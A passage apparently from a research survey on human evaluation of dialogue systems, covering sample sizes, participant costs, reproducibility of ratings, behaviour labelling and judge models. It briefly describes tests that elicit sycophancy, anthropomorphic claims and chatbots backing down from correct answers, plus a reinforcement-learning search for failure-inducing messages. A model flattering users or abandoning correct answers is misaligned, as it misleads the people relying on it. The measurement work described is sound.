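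Researchers also cannot fairly add a new system to an old comparison. When GPT-4o's voice mode became available, Arora and colleagues recorded another 2 hours and 36 minutes of conversation, with only six speakers. The judge agreed with 71.6% of GPT-4o's decisions to let the user continue, compared with 52.8% for Moshi and 44.7% for the chained system. The gap is large, so GPT-4o was probably better at making this decision, but its score came from a different group of sessions. To measure the gap properly, the same people would need to talk with all three systems during the same period.

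Smith and colleagues describe a partial solution in which raters compare a recording of an old system with a recording of a new one. This saves the cost of repeating the old conversations, but the raters have to judge the old recordings again, and the people in them may have been easier or harder to talk to than those in the new ones.

### Exclusions and analysis

Tan and colleagues analyzed data from only 240 of the 343 people who finished their study. A technical fault had lost the records of 34 people, three withdrew consent, one failed an attention check, and two went through the study too quickly. The researchers excluded another 63 because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than it should have been. Because the researchers reported their exclusions, another team could apply the same rules. A team that set the limit at 50% might have kept many of the 63 and got a different result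 from the same data.

One new reason to exclude participants is that they used AI to complete the experiment. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) excluded 26 of its 1,045 participants because they admitted doing this, and others may have done it without admitting it. The researchers had published their exclusion rules in advance, which prevents a team from choosing the rules that give the best result.

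The analysis needs the same openness, but Mei and colleagues found that researchers very rarely calculate in advance how many participants they need or report the statistical uncertainty of their results.

### What the *Talking Turns* study could establish

Arora and colleagues did report uncertainty. The table gives their 95% confidence intervals for the judge's agreement with each system's decisions.

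| Situation | Moshi | Chained system |
|---|---|---|
| System let the user continue after a pause | 48.9–56.5% | 38.4–48.3% |
| System interrupted the user | 31.1–42.0% | 11.8–32.6% |
| System backchannelled | 22.9–63.4% | 0–59.5% |
| User interrupted and took the floor | 26.2–84.0% | 0–35.3% |

Eight hours of conversation were enough to measure common events such as pauses, and to show that the judge agreed with Moshi's interruptions much less often than with people's. They were not enough to show which system backchannelled at better moments, because both backchannelled in only about 0.01% of the possible moments. The reported interval for GPT-4o's interruptions runs from −12.7% to 58.3%, which includes impossible negative percentages and excludes the reported score of 59.3%. There was too little data for statistically significant insights about the rare events, although Arora and colleagues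 write that they had enough for all their evaluations.

Even the narrower intervals are probably too narrow, because Arora and colleagues apparently calculated them from the variation between sessions without accounting for each person contributing several. There were about 49 sessions with Moshi, or between four and five per participant. If sessions with the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the intervals should be about 30% wider.

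The study also reports no ratings from the participants. It compares the systems' timing with the judge's estimate of human timing, but doesn't show whether people minded the interruptions or which system they would rather use.

### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose we want to find out whether people rate one system higher than another on a scale from 1 to 5. If different people rate each system, the number of conversations needed per system is

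n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the smallest difference we want to detect. If we accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance), z₁ is 1.96. If we want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. When σ is 1 and δ is 0.2 points, n is 2 × 2.8² / 0.2², or about 392.

A standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 0.2 points are both realistic. In the study by Smith and colleagues, whole-conversation ratings had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.3. Raters gave a large version of the chatbot BlenderBot an average of 4.19 for preference and a much smaller version 3.97. Each chatbot received about 68 ratings, and a study of that size would detect such a small difference only about a quarter of the time.

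Researchers usually save on recruitment by having each person hold several conversations. But a generous rater is generous every time, so five conversations with one person tell us less than five conversations with five people. To allow for this, we multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. With five conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, and the study needs about 706 conversations per system, from 142 people.

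A study needs fewer conversations if everyone talks with both systems. A generous rater then raises both averages equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. The study needs only 392 × (1 − 0.2), or about 314, conversations per system. Sixty-three people could provide these by having five conversations with each system. This calculation assumes that people differ only in how generous they are, not in which system they prefer. Ten conversations may also be tiring for each person.

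By the same calculation, a rating study the size of *Talking Turns*, with about 45 conversations per system, could reliably detect a difference no smaller than about half a point.

### What participants cost

At five minutes each, 706 conversations per system take 59 hours, or 118 hours for two systems. For example, at $12 an hour, each conversation costs $1 and the whole comparison costs $1,412. At $20 an hour, the comparison costs about $2,350. If 30% of the conversations are unusable, as in the study by Tan and colleagues, these totals rise to about $2,000 and $3,400. They don't include time for instructions and ratings, the platform's fees or the researchers' own work.

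These hourly rates come from recent studies. The higher one is from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), in which people discussed their opinions or wrote emails with a chatbot.

| Study | Started or finished | Analysed | Time per person | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feedback by Design* | 22 started | 20 | About 1 hour | None (volunteers) |
| *Is That Clear?* | 188 finished | 180 | 17 minutes | £3 plus a £0.20 bonus |
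| Tan and colleagues | 343 finished | 240 | 25 minutes | $4 |
| *Practicing with Language Models* | 1,045 recruited | 968 | 20 minutes | $4 |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | – | – | 20 minutes | $6.67 |

Payments to participants are therefore affordable for a company or a funded laboratory that needs one careful comparison. They become a burden when a developer wants to test every new version, or has to pay people to use the old systems again each time. Small improvements are also expensive to detect. Halving the difference a study must detect to 0.1 points quadruples the number of conversations needed, to about 2,800 per system if different people rate each system. Staff time may cost more than participants. Tan and colleagues, for example, built their own chat system and ran three pilots with 80 people before the main study.

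### Ratings, choices and turn-by-turn judgments

The type of question also affects how many conversations a study needs. Smith and colleagues compared several formats in three tests, each pairing the large BlenderBot with a weaker or altered version: one without a minimum reply length, one with far fewer parameters, and one without training on dialogue datasets. The table shows how often the large BlenderBot won on preference, so 50% means the format found no difference. For single ratings, the researchers calculated how often one chatbot's rating would be higher than the other's.

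| Format | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training | Workers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% | 5.7 hours per pair and question |
| Choose between two recorded conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% | 6.0 hours per pair and question |
| Judge each reply from one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% | 4.4 hours per chatbot, together with the final rating |
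| Rate one chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% | (included above) |

No format was the most sensitive in every test. Differences in length are obvious when two conversations are side by side. A reply that ignores the last message stands out most to the person who just wrote it, which may explain the 93%. The turn-by-turn results look somewhat better than they should, because Smith and colleagues left out the early turns and chose the scoring method that best separated the chatbots.

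Single ratings took less time than the paired formats because workers answered all three of the study's questions (about preference, humanness and interest) in one conversation. Comparing two chatbots on all three questions took about 9 hours with single ratings and 17 or 18 with the paired formats. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) also notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than paired choices. The saving grows with the number of systems, because ten systems need ten sets of ratings but form 45 pairs.

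Single ratings are less stable, however. When Smith and colleagues split the data into blocks of 45 minutes of work, the win rate from final ratings typically varied by 14 to 16 percentage points between blocks, compared with 6 to 9 points when people chose between conversations that each chatbot had held with itself. Some of the variation in ratings comes from people using the scale differently. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how satisfied 90 people were with each reply from an AI assistant. Predictions that only reused the same person's earlier scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best prompted judge without access to the person's history.

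Judging every reply shows where a conversation went wrong, which a final rating cannot do. Smith and colleagues found that later replies tended to influence the final rating more than earlier ones. But if six judgments from one conversation have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they contain only about as much information as 1.7 independent judgments.

Offering two replies at every turn also mixes the two systems in one conversation, because it continues from whichever reply the person chose. Neither system then has to continue from its own mistakes. The format would be hard to use for speech too, because listening to two replies before each turn would disrupt the timing. For spoken systems, it makes more sense to have each person talk with both systems and then choose one, as the robot study did.

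### What only a user study can show

An annotator or a judge model can guess how satisfied a user was with a conversation, but only the user can confirm the guess. The user's rating reflects more than the system's quality, as the effect of the delays on GPT-4o's ratings shows, but a developer who wants people to keep using a product needs to know about that effect too.

Success at a real task also depends on the user. A program can check whether an agent booked the flight in its instructions, but only the traveller knows whether it was the flight they wanted. Zhou and colleagues warn that a simulated user may sound natural while approving broken work. Paid participants have a milder version of this problem, because they usually carry out a task someone else invented. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who want to talk to a system may have more natural conversations with it, but other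 teams may struggle to reproduce experiments on a live product.

Measuring how a conversational AI affects its users requires an experiment with people. *Practicing with Language Models* randomly assigned participants to a control group, a video lesson, personal feedback from an AI coach, or both the lesson and the feedback, and collected three conversations from each person. A judge model could score how empathetic the messages were, but a control group of real people was needed to tell whether the coaching had made a difference.

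## How often do repeated human evaluations agree?

In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries repeat published human evaluations of language technology. Most of these evaluations cover summaries, paraphrases and other written text, and few involve dialogue. But dialogue evaluations also require researchers to recruit people, instruct them and combine their judgments, so ReproHum's results give some idea of how well dialogue evaluations might repeat.

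### How many studies could another team repeat?

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how the project looked for suitable studies. They searched papers published between 2018 and 2022 at ACL, a leading language technology conference, and in its associated journal, and found 177 that mentioned both "human evaluation" and "participants". The table shows how many papers remained after each step.

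| Step | Papers left | Reasons for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 177 | – |
| Check for suitability | 116 | No evaluation of their own, specialist participants such as doctors, or payments above about $2,000 |
| Authors replied to emails | 45 | 71 did not reply |
| Authors supplied enough information | 20 | 16 could not send the materials, 8 stopped replying, 1 study was too different |
| All details known | 15 | Details still missing after more questions |

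Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers gave enough public information for another team to repeat the evaluation. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of participant in 37. When authors replied but couldn't help, it was usually because they had left the university where they did the work, often as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files.

The last 15 papers contained 20 fully documented experiments, only one of them on dialogue. Belz and colleagues chose six with a balanced mix of designs and found flaws in five. The flaws included items that were meant to be in random order but weren't, published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were, and attention checks that only some participants had to pass. In one case, the original researchers had used a preferred participant's judgments instead of an average. Belz and colleagues gave up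 on exact repetition and decided to correct and standardise each experiment before two laboratories ran it.

Only 15 of the 116 studies (13%) could be tested, and this figure doesn't measure how many would pass. Authors who keep their files and answer emails may also run more careful evaluations, so the reproductions that followed may make the field look better than it is.

### Scores, rankings and conclusions

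A repeated evaluation can produce the same ranking as the original even when the scores differ considerably. Yao and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the readability of question-and-answer pairs about children's stories from 1 to 5. When another laboratory repeated the evaluation, the average rating fell from 4.95 to 4.38 for human-written pairs, from 4.71 to 3.85 for Yao and colleagues' system, and from 4.08 to 3.14 for a baseline program.

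The ranking is enough for choosing between systems in the same study. But if a later study gives a new system 4.2, that system looks worse than the old one with its published 4.71, even though it might well have scored higher if the same people had rated both.

Two studies can rank systems the same way and still reach different conclusions. For example, both might put system A ahead of system B, while only one finds the difference statistically significant.

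Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, therefore uses separate measures for these results. For rankings, she uses correlations between the two sets of scores. For findings about which system is better, she counts the share of pairs of systems that come out in the same order, which ignores statistical significance. For individual scores, she uses a version of the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with corrections for small samples:

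CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean and s* is the corrected standard deviation. With two scores, s* is 0.886 times the difference between them. A lower CV* means closer agreement.

Suppose a system gets a mean rating of 4.0 in the original study and 3.6 in the repeat, on a scale from 1 to 5. We subtract 1 from each rating so the scale starts at zero, which gives 3.0 and 2.6, with a mean of 2.8. The corrected standard deviation is 0.886 × 0.4, or 0.354, and the sample correction is 1 + 1/8, or 1.125. CV* is therefore 100 × 1.125 × 0.354 / 2.8, or 14.2. With only two scores, the factors 0.886 and 1.125 multiply to almost 1, so CV* is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their shifted mean.

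The shift is necessary because the numbers on a rating scale are arbitrary. If the same people had ticked the same five boxes but the labels had run from 0 to 4, the means would have been 3.0 and 2.6 without any shift. Unshifted, CV* would be 10.5 with the original labels and 14.2 with the 0 to 4 labels, even though the answers were the same.

Even after the shift, CV* depends on where the scores lie on the scale. Mean ratings of 1.6 and 1.2 are also 0.4 apart, but they give a CV* of about 100 because they are near the bottom. Two scores give only a rough estimate of how much results vary in general, and Belz recommends using at least three.

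### What the reproductions found

ReproNLP is a series of shared tasks in which laboratories repeat published evaluations and compare the results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight reproductions of six experiments, none of them on dialogue. The original authors supplied detailed information about all six experiments. The organisers call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. The table gives the average CV* over the systems in each experiment.

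| What people judged | Average CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning preserved in paraphrases (two reproductions) | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both |
| Readability of question-and-answer pairs | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning preserved in sentences rewritten in another style | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries (two reproductions) | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one, 0 of 1 in the other |
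| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight reproductions kept every pair of systems in the original order. One of those five compared only two systems, so it had an even chance of matching the original order by luck. The organisers also list results for 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025. CV* was below 10 for eight of them, between 10 and 30 for thirteen, and above 30 for five.

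The paraphrase experiment produced nearly the same scores when it was repeated. Hosking and Lapata (2021) asked people which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence, and converted the choices into scores from −100 to 100. The best system scored 58 in the original study and 57 in both repeats, which each used 120 evaluators. The worst system scored −39 in the original study and −46 and −45 in the repeats.

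The experiment on rewritten sentences, by Reif and colleagues (2022), gave a very different result. Six people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each rewritten sentence kept the original meaning. The original paper showed the results only as a bar chart, so the second team estimated the scores by counting pixels. The system that came first in the original, with about 90, came last in the repeat, with 46. That drop accounts for five of the nine pairs of systems whose order was not preserved. In each of the other four pairs, the two systems were within 1.5 points of each other in the original, so even a careful repeat could easily change their order.

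The form of the question may explain part of the contrast. In both experiments where people rated readability or meaning on a scale, every system scored lower in the repeat, possibly because the new raters were stricter. Scores can't all fall when people choose between two systems, because a win for one is a loss for the other. Over the three years, the average CV* was 16.4 for comparisons and 23.1 for direct ratings. Evaluations with more raters and fewer possible answers also tended to be more reproducible, while the two least reproducible results came from asking people to count items in a text. These patterns come from a small number of studies that differ in several ways, so they don't show how much each feature matters.

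### A chatbot evaluation that repeated well

Human evaluation of live conversation can give very similar results when repeated. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) evaluated ten chatbots (five models, each with and without a short written personality) and then ran the whole evaluation again. The average scores from the two runs correlated at 0.969.

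The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Each worker had six conversations on topics they chose and typed at least ten messages in each. They rated their agreement with seven statements on a slider from 0 to 100, for example that the chatbot was fun or that it was repetitive.

One of the six chatbots was deliberately bad. It gave random replies from other conversations, with some words replaced. The researchers discarded the ratings of any worker who did not score this chatbot significantly lower than the other five, which removed 30% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. They then rescaled each remaining worker's ratings using that person's average and spread, so that strict and generous workers counted equally.

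The scores also agree closely by Belz's measure. Before rescaling, the ten chatbots' overall scores have an average CV* of about 7, and 40 of the 45 pairs of chatbots are in the same order in both runs. The runs agree less often on whether the difference between two chatbots is significant at the 5% level, matching on 82% of the pairs.

The correlation is so high partly because the chatbots differed so much. Four were clearly worse than the other six in both runs, and the correlation among those six is about 0.82. A developer comparing two versions of the same good chatbot would probably find the ranking harder to repeat.

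Averaging each chatbot's score over 73 to 114 conversations could have helped the two runs agree, as that is enough for many of the differences between individual workers to cancel out. Removing unreliable workers probably helped too, since ratings from pairs of workers who passed the check typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.7, while those who failed agreed little better than chance. Rescaling made little difference because the raw scores from the two runs already correlated at 0.959.

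Ji and colleagues used the same platform, instructions and software both times, so they measured repeatability, and another team might not get the same result. Still, the results hardly changed in the second run, even though its workers were much more likely to fail the check. In a third run, the researchers chose the topics, and the scores correlated with those from the first run at 0.984.

Pay could matter more. Workers received $0.99 for six conversations of nearly seven minutes each, or about $1.50 an hour. ReproHum has its laboratories calculate fair pay, and a team that paid more might attract different workers.

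### A different team evaluates dialogue

*A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output* (Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues, 2022) repeated a study by Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) in which people judged written replies instead of holding live conversations. The original study compared four ways of judging replies: a six-point scale, a ranking from best to worst, and two versions of magnitude estimation, in which people score each reply relative to a reference value such as 100. A separate group of 40 participants used each method to judge replies to 50 short conversations.

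The new team reproduced five of the original study's eight findings. For example, people who had never evaluated dialogue systems were again more consistent than those who had. But the team could not confirm that magnitude estimation gives more reliable ratings than a six-point scale. In the original study, readability ratings on the six-point scale had a consistency of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. In the repeat it was 0.90, about the same as for magnitude estimation.

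Ratings of individual replies agreed less well between the studies than one might expect from these figures. Within each study, the consistency of readability ratings was at least 0.75 for every method. But Braggaar and colleagues found correlations of only 0.39 to 0.64 between each reply's average readability scores in the two studies. The correlations for coherence were higher, at 0.61 to 0.82. Good agreement within one group of raters therefore does not guarantee that another group will give similar scores.

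The conditions also differed. The new team recruited through Prolific and had to rebuild the surveys in different software. Participants using the six-point scale took 58 minutes on average, compared with 33 in the original, and the researchers could not tell why.

### Judge models and unrepeatable ratings

Developers usually test a judge model against one set of human ratings. If another group would have given different ratings, the judge's measured accuracy depends partly on which group the developers recruited.

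When a ReproNLP reproduction contradicted the original study, the organisers gave the same task to several language models, with nearly the same instructions. On factual errors in definitions, the models' scores correlated with the original study's at 0.98 and with the reproduction's at −0.16. Whether a developer considered these models excellent judges or rejected them would therefore depend on which human ratings the developer had. That experiment had just three systems, so the correlations are very unstable. On rewritten sentences, with six systems, the correlations were 0.70 with the original and 0.33 with the reproduction.

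The organisers assume that when the models' ratings agree strongly with one another, the original study and one of the reproductions, those results are more likely to be right than the results of a single study that disagrees. This is reasonable as a rough check, but language models can share the same biases. It would also be circular to use a judge model to decide which human ratings are correct and then use those ratings to show that the judge is accurate.

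More ratings from the same group reduce random noise, but cannot show whether a different group would rank the systems differently. That would require ratings from a second, separately recruited group, and few studies are likely to have this much data. Among the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed that reported the number of annotators, the median was three. Only about half of the reviewed papers with more than one annotator reported how well the annotators agreed. Papers that used human ratings to check judge models did not describe their human evaluations noticeably better than the rest.

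### Do better reporting standards help?

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a questionnaire that records how an evaluation worked, including who the evaluators were, the exact question they answered and how the researchers checked the quality of their work. It would supply much of the information that ReproHum had to request by email. But Belz and colleagues warn that authors can fill it in using such general terms that readers still misunderstand what they did. They suggest that someone outside the study complete the form, because that person would notice what is missing.

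Conferences have also introduced reproducibility checklists, with limited success. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill these in themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details that would help another team repeat an evaluation, and expected most papers to report 15 or 16. They gave credit for any information at all, but the median paper reported seven. Only 29% of papers mentioned what the annotators were paid.

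Good documentation makes it possible to repeat a study, but the results may still differ. The ReproNLP laboratories had detailed information from the original authors and followed a common procedure that included the datasheet, yet the average CV* ranged from 1 to 59.

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan, including its exclusion rules and analysis, before collecting data. It should prevent some of the problems that ReproHum found, such as improvising attention checks and choosing a preferred participant's judgments. It would not catch a programming error that leaves items in a fixed order, or a wrong number in the final paper. ReproNLP's comparison of study designs did not include preregistration, so it cannot show whether preregistered evaluations agree more closely when repeated.

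There is some evidence that attitudes to reproducibility are improving. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, followed researchers' views over time and found a shift towards better practice and greater appreciation of its importance. Some improvements would take little effort. Braggaar and colleagues spent about four hours retyping each of the four surveys from PDF files, and recommend that researchers also share their surveys in a format that others can load directly.

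## Does detecting specific behaviours work better than rating overall quality?

In the ReproNLP reproductions, evaluations tended to be more repeatable when raters had fewer possible answers. Behaviour detection gives them only two, yes or no. Raters judge whether a reply contradicted an earlier one, ignored the user or stated a falsehood, rather than scoring its quality from 1 to 5. Researchers then report how often each behaviour occurred.

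### From labels to rates

Suppose a chatbot helps a user plan a birthday dinner. An annotator reads its five replies in order and marks which of three behaviours each one shows.

| Chatbot's reply | Contradicts itself | Ignores the user | States a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommends a restaurant and correctly gives its opening time as six | No | No | No |
| 2. Confirms that the restaurant has vegetarian dishes | No | No | No |
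| 3. Describes the desserts when the user asks about parking | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Gives the wrong price for the nearest car park | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Gives the opening time as seven when the user checks it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |

A developer can see what to fix from this, but not from an average rating of 3.2. Adding up the rates would be misleading, though, because the fifth reply would count twice. The total would be 80%, but only three of the five replies (60%) have a problem. How we combine conversations also matters. If the same chatbot had a second conversation with 15 replies and no contradictions, it would have contradicted itself in 1 of 20 replies overall, or 5%, but averaging the two conversations' rates would give 10%.

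### How ABC-Eval works

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared detecting specific behaviours with the usual ratings and pairwise choices. Their method, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), gives each reply 16 yes-or-no labels. Most describe faults, such as repeating information or contradicting common knowledge. Others describe neutral or welcome behaviours, such as changing the topic or showing empathy. A chatbot's score on each label is the share of all its replies marked "yes".

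The researchers started with six chatbots and dropped two that could not sustain a conversation. One of these, built to give empathetic replies, answered a question about its job with "I am sure you will do great!" Forty-six students held 400 conversations with the other four, averaging 30 turns each. Third-party annotators applied the 16 labels to every chatbot reply. They also rated each reply and each whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities (Likert ratings), and chose the better of two conversations on each of the same qualities.

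The researchers needed several pilots to get consistent labels. In the first, annotators had to keep up to nine labels in mind at once, and their agreement was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. After the researchers split the work into smaller tasks with one to four labels each, agreement rose to 0.49. Part of that increase came from a change of annotators, but agreement among those with a graduate-level education also rose, from 0.39 to 0.50.

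In the main study, annotators labelled three practice conversations for each task and received an explanation of their mistakes after each one. They qualified only if they made no more than one or two mistakes in the third. Finch and colleagues tried students, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and professional annotators from SurgeHQ, but only the professionals finished a trial of five conversations within two weeks. Too few students took part, and too few of the Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. The professionals earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the other groups, so a team with a smaller budget might struggle to repeat the study.

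### Comparison with ratings and pairwise choices

Annotators agreed more closely on most behaviour labels than on most ratings or pairwise choices, but their agreement was still far from perfect. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) analysed 108 of the conversations, each with two sets of labels. The annotators gave the same answer about self-contradiction for 93% of replies, mainly because self-contradictions are rare. When one annotator marked a self-contradiction, the other did so only 44% of the time. The published figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.65 for the nine behaviours analysed.

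A useful method should also be sensitive enough to tell systems apart. Four chatbots form six pairs, and the table shows how many of these pairs each method distinguished at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot.

| Quality | Behaviour labels | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-contradiction 5, repetition 3, contradicting the user 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
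| Use of information | False fact 6, correct fact 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | Lack of empathy 5, empathy 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | Ignoring the user 2, irrelevance 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over all labels or qualities | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Some behaviour labels were clearly more sensitive than the matching ratings, although not for relevance. But on average, rating each reply revealed as many differences as labelling behaviours. Much of the advantage of behaviour labels over whole-conversation ratings may therefore come from judging every reply, rather than from what is judged. The significance test for behaviour labels treats replies as independent, but replies from the same conversation tend to have the same faults, so some of the differences are probably less certain than they look.

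Finch and colleagues then tested how well each method predicted the students' ratings of their own conversations. Together, the behaviour labels explained more of the variation in ratings than the other methods did, though they had an advantage because there were more of them. The best predictors were labels for emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and common sense. The chatbot's factual accuracy was a poor predictor.

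Labelling a conversation with a shortened set of behaviours took a median of 15.2 minutes, compared with 19.9 minutes for rating every reply, 4.4 for pairwise choices and 2.8 for rating the conversation as a whole. At $20 an hour, 400 conversations would cost about $2,020 to label and $370 to rate as wholes. Finch and colleagues accept that whole-conversation ratings may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality. They recommend adding behaviour labels to find out what a chatbot does well or badly. The evidence supports using labels alongside ratings better than it supports replacing ratings with labels.

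### Replacing the annotators with ChatGPT

Labelling with a language model could remove most of the cost. Finch, Paek and Choi had ChatGPT-3.5 label the 1,634 chatbot replies in their 108 conversations for nine behaviours. Each prompt contained the conversation so far, the next reply and a definition of one behaviour, and the model had to give its reasoning before answering yes or no. The researchers also tested specialised classifiers for the six behaviours that had them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The annotators' score comes from comparing their two sets of labels.

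| Behaviour | Specialised classifier, F1 | ChatGPT-3.5, F1 | Annotators, F1 | Rate according to ChatGPT-3.5 | Rate according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 54 | 19 | 70 | 9% | 38% |
| Lack of empathy | 13 | 27 | 52 | 24% | 14% |
| Contradicting common sense | – | 35 | 56 | 13% | 20% |
| False fact | 16 | 41 | 68 | 9% | 7% |
| Self-contradiction | 31 | 21 | 44 | 15% | 6% |
| Contradicting the user | – | 19 | 49 | 5% | 9% |
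| Repetition | – | 33 | 59 | 9% | 8% |
| Ignoring the user | 25 | 25 | 62 | 43% | 10% |
| Irrelevance | 28 | 41 | 54 | 33% | 16% |

ChatGPT-3.5 did best on false facts and irrelevance, and worst on empathy and the two kinds of contradiction. The specialised classifiers were no better overall. The empathy classifier's 54 looks good only because it labelled 82% of replies as empathetic.

F1 matters because a detector can report nearly the right rate for a behaviour while misjudging many individual replies. ChatGPT-3.5's rate for false facts was nearly right, but largely by luck, since it missed more than half of the false facts and its false alarms made up the number. It found about 63% of the replies that annotators had marked as ignoring the user, but only about 15% of its flags were right, so it reported about four times the annotators' rate.

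To find out why ChatGPT-3.5 made mistakes, the researchers read its reasoning in 360 cases where it disagreed with people. In 23% of them, its reasoning was wrong about ordinary human experience, such as when it accepted "Have a wonderful trip!" as a reply to someone who had no trip planned. In 14%, it failed to account for something from earlier in the conversation, a serious weakness when looking for contradictions and repetition. In another 14%, it applied the behaviour's definition too broadly, such as by counting an obscure fact about a student dormitory as common sense.

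Each automated label cost about $0.02 per conversation, compared with $0.29 to $1.96 for a human label. The saving remains, but the scores are out of date because they describe a model from early 2023.

### Detection with newer models

Newer models detect some behaviours nearly as well as people do. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) tested 12 model configurations, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 600 conversations in six languages between chatbots and simulated users. The models judged whether each of eight problems, most of them similar to ABC-Eval's, occurred anywhere in the conversation. They came close to the human annotators on false statements, repetition and unintelligible text, but even the best models had F1 scores below 40 on lack of empathy and lack of common sense.

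The annotators still significantly outperformed the best model on every problem except unintelligible text. None of the models had high precision, so Mendonça and colleagues expect automatic labels to overstate how common problems are. The test may also have been too easy, because GPT-4.1 helped select the conversations, so problems it could detect are over-represented. Models have improved since then, and the strongest current ones would probably score higher.

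Contradictions still seem difficult to detect. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five annotators and o4-mini looked for ten behaviours in 1,080 turns. Overall, o4-mini agreed with the annotators on the counts for each conversation about as well as they agreed with one another, but the correlations were weak for three kinds of inconsistency, including logical contradiction. Matching how often a behaviour occurs in a conversation is also easier than matching the turns in which it occurs, as ChatGPT-3.5's results for false facts illustrate.

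Detectors do better when the definition is narrow and the right answer is known. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) manually checked 900 automatic labels for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination and found that 6.5% were wrong. In one of the sycophancy tests, a user who claims expertise gives the wrong country for a place on the African coast and asks the model to agree. The detector only has to check whether the model agrees. But if a behaviour occurs in only 5% of replies, a 6.5% error rate is large, and a developer would need some human labels to correct the measured rate.

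### Criteria for a single conversation

A general label such as "contradicts the user" has to fit every conversation, which leaves room for interpretation. Evaluators can reduce this by writing a criterion for a single test conversation. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy early on and asks for a dessert recipe ten turns later. The criterion could be whether the recipe contains nuts, which is much easier to judge than whether the chatbot took earlier messages into account.

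*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests for specific behaviours. Each test case has an objective, a conversation and a rule that returns 1 if the replies meet the criteria and 0 if they don't. One objective is to find out whether a model backs down from a correct answer when the user challenges it. In the simplest version, a program can search the reply for the words "I made a mistake".

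Fixed tests of this kind go out of date quickly. Models released within a year of one such test, from February 2024, scored nearly perfectly on it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train another model to write messages that made a particular chatbot fail. With a few thousand attempts per task, this approach had average success rates between 19% and 77% on three tasks, whereas the fixed tests found few or no failures. The newer chatbots still had the weakness, but exposing it took different wording. These success rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them.

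### Behaviours that change how people see a system

Behaviour detection can also measure conduct that is not clearly good or bad. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measures 14 behaviours that could make a chatbot seem human, such as claiming to have a body, expressing feelings or validating the user. In one example, a user describes anxiety at parties, and the chatbot suggests breathing exercises that it claims have helped it.

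A simulated user held 960 five-exchange conversations with each of four chatbots. A program counted first-person pronouns, and three prompted judges from different companies looked for the other 13 behaviours. Each judge labelled every message three times and used its most common answer, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it. The judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first occurrences came after the first exchange, so a single-question test would have missed those occurrences.

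Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether these behaviours affect people. They had 1,101 participants talk with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, participants rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This is better evidence of validity than agreement with annotators, because it connects the labels to the impressions of people who used the system. However, the prompts changed many behaviours at once, so the result supports the list as a whole but cannot show which behaviours made the difference.

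### Problems that are not on the list

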